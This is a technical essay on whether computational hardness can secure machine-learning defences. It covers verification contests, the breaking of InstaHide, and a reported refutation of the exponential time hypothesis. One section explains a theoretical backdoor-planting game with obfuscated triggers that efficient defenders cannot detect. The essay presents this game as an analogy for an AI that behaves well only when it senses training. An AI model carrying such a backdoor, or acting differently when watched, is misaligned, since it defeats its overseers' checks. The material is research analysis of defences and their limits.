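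These results suggest starting with the step that connects the hard problem to the defence. Readers can try zero, empty and boundary values in every check, compare the distribution in the proof with the one the system uses, and test whether the stated parameters meet the theorem's conditions. For the defence by Garg and colleagues, which attaches a digital signature to each input, readers would examine how the classifier verifies signatures before questioning the signature scheme.

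The main reason to start there is that these checks take little work. One counterexample is enough, and anyone can verify it, whereas refuting a well-studied assumption usually takes new mathematics. The eight failures don't show how common such faults are, because the constructions were not a random sample and the method favours faults that a computer can confirm. Three other targets withstood the search, although their proofs guaranteed less than a casual reader might think. Faults also occur lower down. Two other cases in the same study failed in the assumption itself or in the count of the resources the attack needs. In July 2026, Anthropic reported an AI-found attack that exploits a symmetry in the lattice problem on which the signature scheme HAWK rests.

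## Worst case and typical case: which instances are hard

The reduction from 3-SAT to neural networks shows that, if P differs from NP, no polynomial-time attack works on every network. A defence needs more than that. Attacks must fail on the networks, keys or images that the defence actually produces, and they must fail nearly every time. With the quantifiers written out, NP-hardness gives the first of these statements and a defence needs the second:

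$$\text{for every efficient attack } A \text{ there is an instance } x \text{ on which } A \text{ fails;}$$

$$\text{for every efficient attack } A,\quad \Pr_{x \sim D}[A \text{ succeeds on } x] \le \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which the defence draws its instances. In the first statement, each attack may have its own hard instance, and these instances may be so rare that they never occur in practice. The second statement is a strong form of average-case hardness. Its $\delta$ has to be tiny, because if $\delta$ is one in a thousand and a million people use the defence, an attack may work on about a thousand of them.

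Graph colouring is hard in the worst case but easy for almost all graphs generated by coin tosses. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and the problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to give linked points different colours. This is NP-complete. Suppose a graph has 4,000 points, and a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Any given four points are all linked to one another with probability 1/64, and four such points need four colours. We can therefore split the points into 1,000 groups of four and check whether any group is fully linked. If one is, three colours are not enough. This check takes at most 6,000 look-ups and settles all but about one in seven million of these graphs.

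Security engineers also use "worst case" to mean the strongest attacker, who knows the design and uses the best available method. Both statements above already cover that attacker, since both begin with "every efficient attack". They differ only in how the instance is chosen. A designer who calls a defence "secure in the worst case" may mean that even the strongest attacker fails, or only that each attacker fails on at least one instance, which gives users almost no protection.

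### NP-hard problems that solvers handle

Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a small change to an input can alter a neural network's label is NP-complete, but programs routinely settle this question for image classifiers with thousands of neurons. An annual contest compares these programs, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which ranked 13 tools. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The tool must either prove the property or return an input that violates it, which for a robustness property is a working attack. The time limits for a set of related instances can total at most six hours, so each instance in a set of 100 gets at most 3.6 minutes on average, on one rented machine.

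The winner in both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on the values inside the network over all the permitted inputs. If the limits show that a ReLU neuron's sum is always positive or always negative, that neuron is fixed on or off. The tool then splits the problem into cases by whether the undecided neurons are on or off, and drops a case once the limits prove the property there. A network with 600 ReLU neurons has $2^{600}$ on-off patterns, but if a small change to the input can switch only 20 of them, about a million patterns remain, and the limits often rule out many of these together. This reduction isn't available for a network built from a 3-SAT formula, because each input can take any value from 0 to 1, and nearly all of the neurons stay undecided.

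The solvers still fail on many questions, and Ladner and colleagues call verification an open problem. Larger networks and larger permitted changes leave more neurons undecided, which can make the number of cases grow exponentially. The contest awards 10 points for a right answer, none for running out of time, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer, so a tool does better to give up than to guess. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that the team behind the tool NNV added a method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

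Rounding causes a different kind of failure, because many of the algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the computers that run the networks round. An input very close to the limit can therefore violate the property in one program and satisfy it in another. Earlier contests allowed a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to meet the specification exactly. If the network's output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers no longer treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

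A solver running out of time is weak evidence of security, because the solver has to cover every permitted input to prove that no attack exists, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. The quick attacks that Marro and Lombardi tried found changes nearly as small as the smallest possible. The contest's instances also aren't a random sample of networks, since researchers propose them and the competing teams vote on which sets go into the main track.

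### InstaHide and the missing step

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) did argue from worst-case hardness for their defence, InstaHide, which was meant to let hospitals, for example, train a shared model without revealing their patients' scans. In the version they considered more secure, the data owner blends two private images with $k-2$ images from a large public collection, in random proportions, and then flips the sign of each number in the blend with probability one half. The owner picks new images, proportions and signs for every encoding, and blends the labels in the same proportions as the images so that a model can still learn from the result. With $k = 6$, a model trained this way correctly classified about 90 per cent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 95 per cent after ordinary training.

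Huang and colleagues first count the combinations an attacker would face by trying every selection from about $10^7$ public images. There are $10^{7(k-2)}$ of them, which is $10^{14}$ for $k = 4$ and $10^{28}$ for $k = 6$. To argue that no attack is much faster, they use *k*-SUM, the problem of deciding whether some $k$ of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. In the version for images, the numbers are vectors and the total is a given vector.

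Trying every selection in *k*-SUM takes about $n^k$ steps, but the best methods take about $n^{\lceil k/2 \rceil}$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For $k = 4$, for example, a solver can list the sums of all pairs and look for two that cancel out, which takes roughly $n^2$ steps. A well-known conjecture holds that no method can lower the exponent $\lceil k/2 \rceil$. Even if the conjecture is true, it supports a lower bound of only about the square root of the exhaustive count. For vectors, the paper cites a theorem that gives a bound of $n^{\Omega(k)}$ when the vectors are long enough, but the theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithms from Anthropic and OpenAI refuted in October 2026.

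The larger gap is between these problems and photographs. The conjecture implies that every fast method fails on some collection of vectors, but InstaHide's security required every fast method to fail on nearly all the encodings it makes from real pictures. No reduction shows that the first implies the second. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that "Of course, images are not worst-case vectors," and then rely on experiments in which the obvious attacks failed.

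In their own paper, Huang and colleagues break Mixup, which blends images without flipping signs, in time proportional to the size of the public collection. They can do this even though the worst-case argument applies to Mixup at least as well as to InstaHide, since finding the public images in a Mixup blend is almost exactly the vector problem. After each image has been scaled to the same length and centred on zero, the attacker multiplies the blend by each public image, number by number, and adds up the products. Unrelated photographs score close to zero. With $k = 4$ and 3,072 numbers per image, the paper's estimates are about 0.24 for an image in the blend and at most about 0.04 for any other. The attack therefore takes ten million comparisons instead of a search through $10^{21}$ combinations.

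Any security InstaHide has beyond this must come from the sign flips. The paper supports these with a count of the possible sign patterns, $2^d$ for an image of $d$ numbers, and an experiment in which a neural network trained to restore the signs corrected only half of the flipped ones.

### How the attack worked

Huang and colleagues published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made with $k = 6$, as a challenge. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) recovered near-identical copies of all 100 images in under an hour.

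They first made every number positive, which loses some information but removes the effect of the secret sign flips. They then trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings contain the same private image, and it was right for 91 per cent of unseen pairs. Huang and colleagues had conjectured that this task was hard, partly because a standard statistical test could not distinguish encodings of different images.

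Comparing all pairs of the 5,000 encodings took ten minutes. The attackers used the results to form 100 groups, one per private image. They also trained a second network that compares an encoding with four members of a group at once, which raised the accuracy to 96 per cent. Each encoding contains exactly two private images, so they assigned each encoding to its two best groups, while keeping the groups equal in size. They worked out most of the proportions from the blended labels. Finally, they searched for the 100 images that best explain all 5,000 encodings, treating the public images as random noise.

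The attack never identifies any of the public images, so the $10^{28}$ possible selections don't slow it down. Raising $k$ helps the attacker, because more public images average into smoother noise. According to the worst-case argument, each increase of 1 in $k$ should have made an attack ten million times harder.

On test sets that Carlini and colleagues made from CIFAR images, the attack took two hours of GPU time and two hours of CPU time. These times exclude training the first comparison network, which they did once for all their attacks. They checked their reconstructions of the challenge images against originals they had extracted separately by exploiting a weakness in the InstaHide software's random number generator.

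A second attack needs only one encoding of each private image, but the attacker must have the exact public images. It restores the signs with a trained network, then repeatedly finds the public image that best matches the blend and subtracts it. With $k = 4$, one private image in each blend and a pool of 9,900 public images, it identified all three public images in 69 per cent of cases.

Carlini and colleagues also prove a limit on every scheme of this type. If models can learn from the encoded data, an attacker can choose two datasets of $n$ examples that differ in one example and tell their encodings apart with an advantage of about $1/(3n)$ over guessing. For 100 examples, that is about a third of a percentage point. This advantage rules out the kind of secrecy that encryption provides, but it would not by itself expose anyone's picture.

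In a later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues accept that the recovered images are faithful and note that their security analysis may need revising. They reply that the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images. If the whole hour scaled that way, an attack on 10,000 images would take a million hours, or over a century, on the same hardware. They also reply that the challenge published the encodings themselves. In the intended use, each participant shares only gradients, the adjustments to the model that it calculates from its encoded data, so an attacker would first have to reconstruct the encodings from the gradients.

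The first point is correct about this attack, but it gives only an upper bound, from one method that its inventors had not tried to speed up. Accepting the second means giving up the original argument. Huang and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker who sees every encoding, and inferred that the training protocol was safe because the encoding was. The protocol may still be safe, but their argument no longer shows this, because the encoding has been broken.

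Carlini and colleagues ask designers to make precise, falsifiable claims. Garg and colleagues describe one standard from cryptography, under which a security claim is falsifiable if anyone who can break the scheme can demonstrate it by winning a game against a polynomial-time challenger. The InstaHide challenge came close to this standard, but it set no numerical threshold for success, counting an attack as successful if it "substantially recovers a significant fraction" of the images.

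### When the distribution is stated

Whether a theorem shows that attacks on classifiers succeed or fail can depend on the distribution of the inputs. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider product distributions, in which each of an input's $n$ entries is drawn independently. They prove that a polynomial-time attacker can defeat any classifier that already makes a fixed share of errors, by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ entries.

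The attacker works through the input's entries in order. At each one, they fill in the remaining entries at random many times to estimate how likely the finished input is to be misclassified. If some value for the current entry would raise this probability by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, they switch to it. If the existing value would lower the probability, they replace it with one that doesn't. Otherwise they leave it alone. A probability can't exceed 1, so on average the attacker can make only about $\sqrt{n}$ of the large jumps, and the proof shows that the other replacements don't add many more. The attacker must be able to query the classifier, look up correct labels and draw sample inputs.

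If the classifier starts with error rate $\mu$ and the attacker wants to raise it to $\rho$, the average number of changed entries is at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln \frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

For a million entries, an error rate of 10 per cent and a target of 99 per cent, this is about 46,000 changes, or under 5 per cent of the input. For 3,072 entries, the size of a CIFAR image, and an error rate of 5 per cent, it is about 5,100. That is more than the number of entries, so the theorem gives no useful bound at this size. It also doesn't apply to photographs, because it requires independent entries and neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

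Garg and colleagues built a classifier that checks a digital signature on every input, which shows that hardness can protect a classifier for a different distribution. This is compatible with the result for independent entries, because a signature depends on the message it signs. In the full construction, every input comes with its own freshly generated key for checking the signature, because otherwise the classifier would need a key it could not learn from the examples. An attacker could replace this key with their own, so the construction stores it in an error-correcting code. A simple code of this kind repeats each bit five times, so an attacker must alter three copies to change one bit. A time-limited attacker can change a fixed fraction of the encoded key and gain almost nothing. An attacker with unlimited time needs only the few changes that fool the underlying classifier, plus the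 bits of a short forged signature.

This construction has the step that InstaHide lacks, because cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme for randomly generated keys, and the attacker faces keys generated the same way. The drawback is that someone must sign the inputs before the attacker gets to them, and a road sign in front of a camera carries no signature. Garg and colleagues present their result as proof that hardness can help with some learning task, and leave open whether it can help with a practical one such as image classification.

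### A backdoor with a random trigger

A third choice is to let the attacker choose almost everything and draw only one thing at random. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines such a game for backdoors, which are planted changes that make a model misbehave on a trigger. The attacker plants the backdoor, and the defender tries to notice when somebody uses it.

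1. The attacker picks a distribution $D$ of inputs and a function $f$ from an agreed class. Each function answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker picks a second function $f^*$ from the class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which. The defender sees the function's full description, and the attacker knows the defender's method.

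It matters that the attacker chooses $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 at the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at some other random point. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random point, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

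With the steps in the right order, the defender's chances depend on how hard the class is to learn, as measured by its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability $1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)$ or one half, whichever is larger, and that no defender can improve on this except in the constant hidden by the $\Theta$.

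The defender learns a replacement for the suspect function from a sample of its inputs and outputs. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the replacement tends to predict the clean function's output. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's output. By the estimate in the proof, the failure rate is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. For a class with $d = 1{,}000$ and backdoors that affect one input in a million, this is 1.5 per cent. With $d$ at a billion, the same guarantee holds only for backdoors that affect at most one input in a trillion.

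This learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, then a polynomial-time defender can detect backdoors in it, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Detection can be much faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input, and when inputs are uniformly random, few of them need a long series. A defender can therefore run the given input through the tree once and report a backdoor if the series is unusually long.

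The fast defender loses on the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. This result assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation does too. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker lets $f$ be a scrambled program that computes random-looking bits from a secret key. To make $f^*$, the attacker removes from the key whatever would reveal the bit at the trigger, and makes the program output the opposite bit there. The two functions differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win, but a polynomial-time defender has only a negligible advantage over guessing.

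Here the hardness protects the attacker who planted the backdoor, and it is average-case hardness because the attacker draws the key at random. The result concerns functions that somebody has deliberately scrambled. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, though a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They study the game as an analogy for an AI system that behaves well only when it detects signs of being in training, but they note that the analogy is imperfect because nobody draws that system's trigger at random.

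### From the worst case to the average case

For some problems, random instances are provably as hard as the hardest ones. A worst-case to average-case reduction turns any instance into random instances, so a method that solves a reasonable share of the random ones can be used to solve every instance.

The simplest example uses remainders. When the powers of 2 are divided by 11, they leave every remainder from 1 to 10. To find the power that leaves 9, we pick a random exponent, say 3, and multiply 9 by $2^3$ to get 72, which leaves 6. A solver finds that $2^9$ leaves 6. Subtracting 3 from that exponent gives the answer, $2^6 = 64$, which does leave 9. Because we picked the 3 at random, the remainder given to the solver was equally likely to be any of the ten. With a prime hundreds of digits long in place of 11, a solver that works on 1 per cent of remainders can solve any of them after about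 100 tries on average, each with a new random exponent. The prime never changes, so the argument gives no protection against a badly chosen prime.

Ajtai found the first reduction of this kind for lattices in 1996. It starts from any lattice, described by a set of long vectors that generate it. These vectors mark out a box that repeats across the whole grid. The reduction then has four steps:

1. Draw many random displacements, just long enough that each one is almost equally likely to end anywhere in the box, if it doesn't matter which copy of the box it ends in.
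2. Cut the box into $q$ slices in each direction and write down the slice numbers for each endpoint. Whatever the lattice was, these lists of numbers are almost perfectly random.
3. Give the lists to a solver for random instances, which finds a combination with small whole-number coefficients in which every total is a multiple of $q$.
4. Combine the displacements in the same way, after correcting each for its endpoint's exact position within the slice. The result is a point of the original lattice, and it is close to the origin because everything that went into it was small.

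Repeating this produces shorter and shorter lattice vectors, down to a limit. It works because a lattice looks the same from each of its points, so moderate noise hides which lattice the instance came from. There is no obvious way to do this to a 3-SAT formula, since adding random conditions can change whether it has a solution.

Regev's reduction for learning with errors has the same purpose. Neither reduction is known to start from an NP-hard problem. Both start from problems that need only approximately short vectors, and the approximation allowed is too loose for the known NP-hardness proofs to apply. The losses can also be enormous, as the gap of $2^{504}$ showed, and how much confidence the lattice assumptions deserve today is a separate question. The guarantee also holds only for instances drawn from the distribution in the theorem, and the encrypted-computation scheme that Olejnik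 broke did not always meet this condition.

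## The hardness assumption, and what happens when it is refuted

Every reduction starts from a problem that is assumed to be hard. Regev's reduction assumes that short vectors in lattices are hard to find, and the defence by Garg and colleagues assumes that nobody can quickly forge the signatures it uses. Such a proof supports its conclusion only if its assumption is true, and one of the most widely used assumptions in complexity theory was refuted in October 2026.

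### A quick test for claims without an assumption

Some claims don't name an assumption. To test one, suppose the attacker has the network's weights and can quickly check a candidate attack by running the network on it. The question "Does this network have an attack of 1,000 bits?" is then in NP. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm would answer every question of this kind, and the attacker could use it to find an attack one bit at a time. They would ask whether any attack starts with 0, write down 0 if so and 1 if not, and then ask about the next bit. After 1,000 quick answers they would have the whole attack.

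So an unconditional proof that finding such attacks takes more than polynomial time would also prove that P differs from NP. Moving to a harder class doesn't avoid this. Marro and Lombardi's defence that runs its own attack gives the attacker a $\Sigma_2^P$-hard problem, but if P equalled NP, every problem in $\Sigma_2^P$ could be solved in polynomial time too.

A paper with a bound of this kind must therefore state an assumption, restrict the attacker, or prove a result that would be a historic breakthrough. The usual restriction is that the attacker can only send queries, as in the yes/no bound for the secret trigger.

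Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicted that no person or machine would do so in his lifetime. Researchers can't prove much weaker statements either. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem*, they can't even rule out an algorithm that solves satisfiability problems in quadratic time.

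In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved a lower bound for the permanent. The result is called VP ≠ VNP and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP, because it covers only methods that add and multiply, and ordinary programs may be much more powerful. Anthropic's bound is $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ operations. For a table with 1,000 rows, using base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, that is about three million operations, while the best known method takes about $2^{1000}$.

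*Frontiers of Computer Science* published "SAT requires exhaustive search", a paper whose title implies that P differs from NP. Aaronson calls the paper nonsense and reports that the editor-in-chief declined to retract it after several complexity theorists objected.

### Why NP-hard never meant exponential

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not give a defender an exponential bound. Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, illustrates this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Trying every order takes about $n!$ steps, a method that reuses partial results takes about $2^n$, and an algorithm from 2010 takes about $1.657^n$. The problem is NP-complete, so P ≠ NP would rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, but it would not rule out one that takes $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. For 10,000 points, such an algorithm would take $2^{100}$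 steps, compared with about $2^{7{,}300}$ for the 2010 algorithm.

A more extreme, though artificial, example is 3-SAT with each $n$-variable formula padded with blanks until it is $n^{10}$ symbols long. The padded problem is still NP-complete, because adding the blanks takes polynomial time. But an input with 20 variables is about ten trillion symbols long and has only about a million settings of the variables to try, so reading the input takes longer than trying them all.

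### Ranking assumptions

Researchers who want exponential bounds have to assume more than P ≠ NP. One assumption is stronger than another if it implies the other and the reverse is not known to hold. A stronger assumption supports larger bounds but is also more likely to be false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) discuss a series of assumptions about satisfiability. Several of them form the chain shown in the table, where each assumption implies those below it. *k*-SAT is the version of 3-SAT with up to *k* variables in each condition.

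| Assumption | What it rules out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong exponential time hypothesis | Solving *k*-SAT for every *k* in $2^{0.99n}$ steps, or with any other fixed number below 1 in place of 0.99 | False |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Solving 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps | False |
| Satisfiability hypothesis | Solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 | Open |
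| Positive power index | Solving 3-SAT in $2^{n^{\beta}}$ steps, for some fixed $\beta$ above 0 | Open |
| P ≠ NP | Solving 3-SAT in polynomial time | Open |

Cryptographic assumptions are separate from those in the table. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. If they exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody knows how to prove the converse. Even the exponential time hypothesis would not have given one-way functions, because, like every assumption in the table, it concerns only the worst case.

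Besides an assumption's strength, it matters how easily someone could show that it is false. The cryptographer Moni Naor proposed this criterion in 2003. Under his standard, someone should ideally be able to refute an assumption by solving random puzzles whose answers a challenger can check quickly. The assumption that factoring is hard meets this standard. The challenger multiplies two large random primes, publishes the product, and can check an answer with one multiplication.

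The assumption that a particular program scrambler achieves indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't obviously meet this condition. The assumption concerns pairs of programs with the same behaviour, so the challenger would have to check that two programs agree on all $2^n$ inputs.

Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai argued in a 2016 position paper that Naor's standard allows too many assumptions. A designer can simply assume that the new scheme is secure. This assumption is often easy to test, but a security proof that relies on it only restates it. Goldwasser and Kalai want assumptions that are independent of the constructions that rely on them, so that others have a reason to study them. The assumption that nobody can recover photographs from InstaHide encodings does not meet this requirement, although the public challenge made it quite easy to refute. The assumption that nobody can factor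 large numbers quickly does meet it, since mathematicians studied factoring long before anyone used it for encryption.

### The exponential time hypothesis and its refutation

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case on formulas with $n$ variables. The constant could be tiny, but even if it were 0.01, the worst case with 10,000 variables would need at least $2^{100}$ steps.

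The hypothesis is false. Anthropic reports that on 16 October 2026 one of its research models found the core of a $2^{o(n)}$ algorithm, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. OpenAI announced its own algorithm on 26 October. Both have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and Szeider confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statement expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had also produced an 18-page elementary proof, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

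OpenAI's algorithm counts the solutions of a formula, which also shows whether it has any. Counting is much faster when the variables fall into separate groups. If no condition mixes the first 50 variables with the other 50, the algorithm can count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts, which takes $2 \times 2^{50}$ trials instead of $2^{100}$. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm alters the formula until it nearly splits, then works out the original formula's count.

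Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version with a small example. Take three variables and two conditions:

> (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*)

Five of the eight settings satisfy both conditions. The algorithm represents each condition by a polynomial that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails. It multiplies the two polynomials and sums the product over all eight settings, which gives 5. The conditions share *y*, so the formula doesn't split into parts with no variables in common.

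Replacing the *y* in the second condition with $(1-T)y + Tz$, where $T$ is an adjustable number, makes the total $5 - 2T$. At $T = 1$ the second condition becomes "*z* or *z*", so the two conditions share no variables and we can multiply their solution counts. The first has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is $3 \times 1 = 3$. The total falls by 2 for each unit increase in $T$, so at $T = 0$, which gives the original formula, it is $3 + 2 = 5$.

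For larger formulas the total is a longer polynomial in $T$. The algorithm calculates its values and rates of change at several points where the formula almost splits, and reconstructs the value at $T = 0$. Most of the work goes into the rates of change and the remaining links between groups. An appendix to OpenAI's paper uses a different method to get the best bound,

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

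The exponent is $n$ multiplied by a constant and by $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. This last factor shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$, which refutes the hypothesis. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for $10^{100}$.

### An algorithm that never gets to start

OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant in the exponent. Dias and Lima calculated how many variables a formula needs before the bound falls below the $2^n$ steps of trying every setting. It needs about $10^{32}$ if the constant is 2, about $10^{126}$ if it is 3, and about $10^{3517}$ if it is 10. The last two figures are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about $10^{80}$.

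The version of Szeider's algorithm with the best bound tries every setting when there are fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. This threshold comes from the algorithm's rules for when to use the new method. The version in the main text tries every setting when there are fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

Passing Szeider's threshold isn't enough to save time. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The guaranteed running time stays above $2^n$ until the number of variables and clauses exceeds about $2^{1{,}030{,}000{,}000}$. They also compared part of the estimate with exact counts for small cases and found the exponents within 10 to 13 per cent of each other, so a more careful analysis of the same algorithm probably wouldn't change this conclusion.

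Computer scientists call this a galactic algorithm because it beats simpler methods only on inputs too large ever to occur. On every formula that fits in a computer, it does the same work as before October. It is slower than older algorithms, such as the 1985 one that takes about $1.62^n$ steps. Fortnow predicts on Computational Complexity that no version of it will beat the method that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

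The proof of a bound can therefore fail while the best practical attack stays the same. But the thresholds are properties of one algorithm, and a better algorithm might have much lower ones. Dias and Lima prove that, under their model of its running time, the version in their example needs at least $2^{c\sqrt{n}}$ steps on typical random formulas, for some constant $c$, so it can't become fast on them without a change of method. They also point out that this limit doesn't apply to the two sharper versions in OpenAI's paper.

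The hypothesis would have done badly on Naor's test. Solving a particular formula in a public challenge could not have refuted it, because it concerns growth as $n$ goes to infinity and leaves $c$ open. Only a proof could refute it, so 27 years without a refutation was weaker evidence for the hypothesis than 27 years of unbroken factoring challenges would have been for the hardness of factoring.

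### What falls

Every lower bound that rests on the hypothesis has lost that support, but some of those bounds may still be true. A false assumption can have true consequences, as Fortnow observes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

Some of the bounds are false. In *independent set*, the task is to find a large group of points in a network with no links between them, and in *vertex cover*, to find a small group that touches every link. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists both among the problems that now have subexponential algorithms, which exist because solvers can translate these problems into 3-SAT without adding too many variables.

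For other problems, researchers no longer have a proof of hardness, but they have no faster algorithm either. The same paper studies problems in which the chosen points must also be connected. The natural way to express this in a formula takes about $n \log n$ variables. With that many variables, OpenAI's bound has an exponent of about $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, which is larger than $n$, so trying every choice is faster. For a similar reason, Computational Complexity reports no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, where the best algorithms still take roughly $2^n$ steps.

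The direction of the translation also matters for attacks on neural networks. Without the hypothesis, Sälzer and Lange's construction no longer shows that finding an input with a chosen output can take exponential time. But a faster algorithm for solving formulas doesn't provide a faster attack on networks. An attacker would need to translate the network into a formula, and if that added too many variables, the algorithm would lose its advantage.

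### What stands

NP-hardness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, so the theorems by Sälzer and Lange and by Marro and Lombardi remain true if it is refuted. Query bounds, such as those for the trigger and for Głuch and Urbanke's classifiers, also remain true because they apply even to attackers with unlimited computing power.

Many of the lost bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under the satisfiability hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms are compatible with this hypothesis. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also notes that they don't lower the power of $n$ in the exponent by a fixed amount, whereas an algorithm with exponent $n^{0.99}$ would.

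Brunner and colleagues give a rule for recalculating a bound. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with $s$ variables and clauses in total into an instance of size at most about $s^b$. Under the satisfiability hypothesis, no algorithm solves every instance of size $N$ in

$$2^{O(N^{1/b - \varepsilon})}$$

steps, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. A chain of reductions multiplies the values of $b$, so two reductions that each square the size leave an exponent of only about $N^{1/4}$.

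Sälzer and Lange's networks have $b = 1$ if size is the number of ReLU neurons. In that case, the hypothesis rules out any attack that works on all networks with $N$ ReLU neurons in $2^{N^{0.99}}$ steps. If size is instead the number of entries in the full table of weights, $b = 2$. The rule doesn't give a number of steps for any particular network, because it ignores constants and allows any $\varepsilon$.

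The small loss in the exponent can matter. In one problem, the input is a square table of points with $k$ rows, and the task is to pick one point from each row so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. Trying every choice takes $k^k$ steps, and the exponential time hypothesis implied that no method could do much better. The satisfiability hypothesis doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes $2^k$ steps. For $k = 100$, that is about $10^{30}$ instead of $10^{200}$. According to Brunner and colleagues, Szeider proposes assuming the old bound for this problem directly. This keeps the results that depend on the bound but adds an assumption that few people have tried to refute.

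### Choosing a replacement

The satisfiability hypothesis is safer than the one it replaces because it is weaker. Nobody has refuted it since 1990, but that is only modest evidence for it, because researchers paid more attention to the stronger hypothesis for most of that time. Brunner and colleagues have listed weaker assumptions to use if it is refuted.

Other assumptions were refuted in the same month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and researchers had conjectured that no algorithm could lower the exponent in its $n^2$ running time. Gasarch reports on the blog Computational Complexity that Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about $n^{1.9992}$ steps. It also found an algorithm that calculates the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network in $n^{2.9995}$ steps, where the conjectured minimum was $n^3$. A fourth well-known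 assumption, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true.

The 3SUM result affects InstaHide, whose designers relied partly on the conjecture about the *k*-SUM exponent. 3SUM is the case $k = 3$, so the conjecture is false as a statement about every $k$. In practice, the new exponent reduces the work for ten million numbers by only about 1.3 per cent, ignoring constants.

Gasarch half-seriously suggests replacing the 3SUM conjecture with one that rules out any algorithm faster than $n^{1.5}$, "at least until AI gives an $O(n^{1.499999})$ algorithm". The original conjecture matched the best algorithm that researchers had found in decades of trying, but nothing in particular supports 1.5. An assumption chosen only because it survived the latest result deserves less trust than one with independent evidence.

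### The refutation as a tool for attackers

Refuting the hypothesis affects more than the theorems that assumed it. The new algorithm can also speed up any problem that translates efficiently into 3-SAT. Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one is such a problem, since it reduces to counting the solutions of a formula. *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) examines which circuits become easier to simulate and concludes that quantum computers' advantage has probably not changed much.

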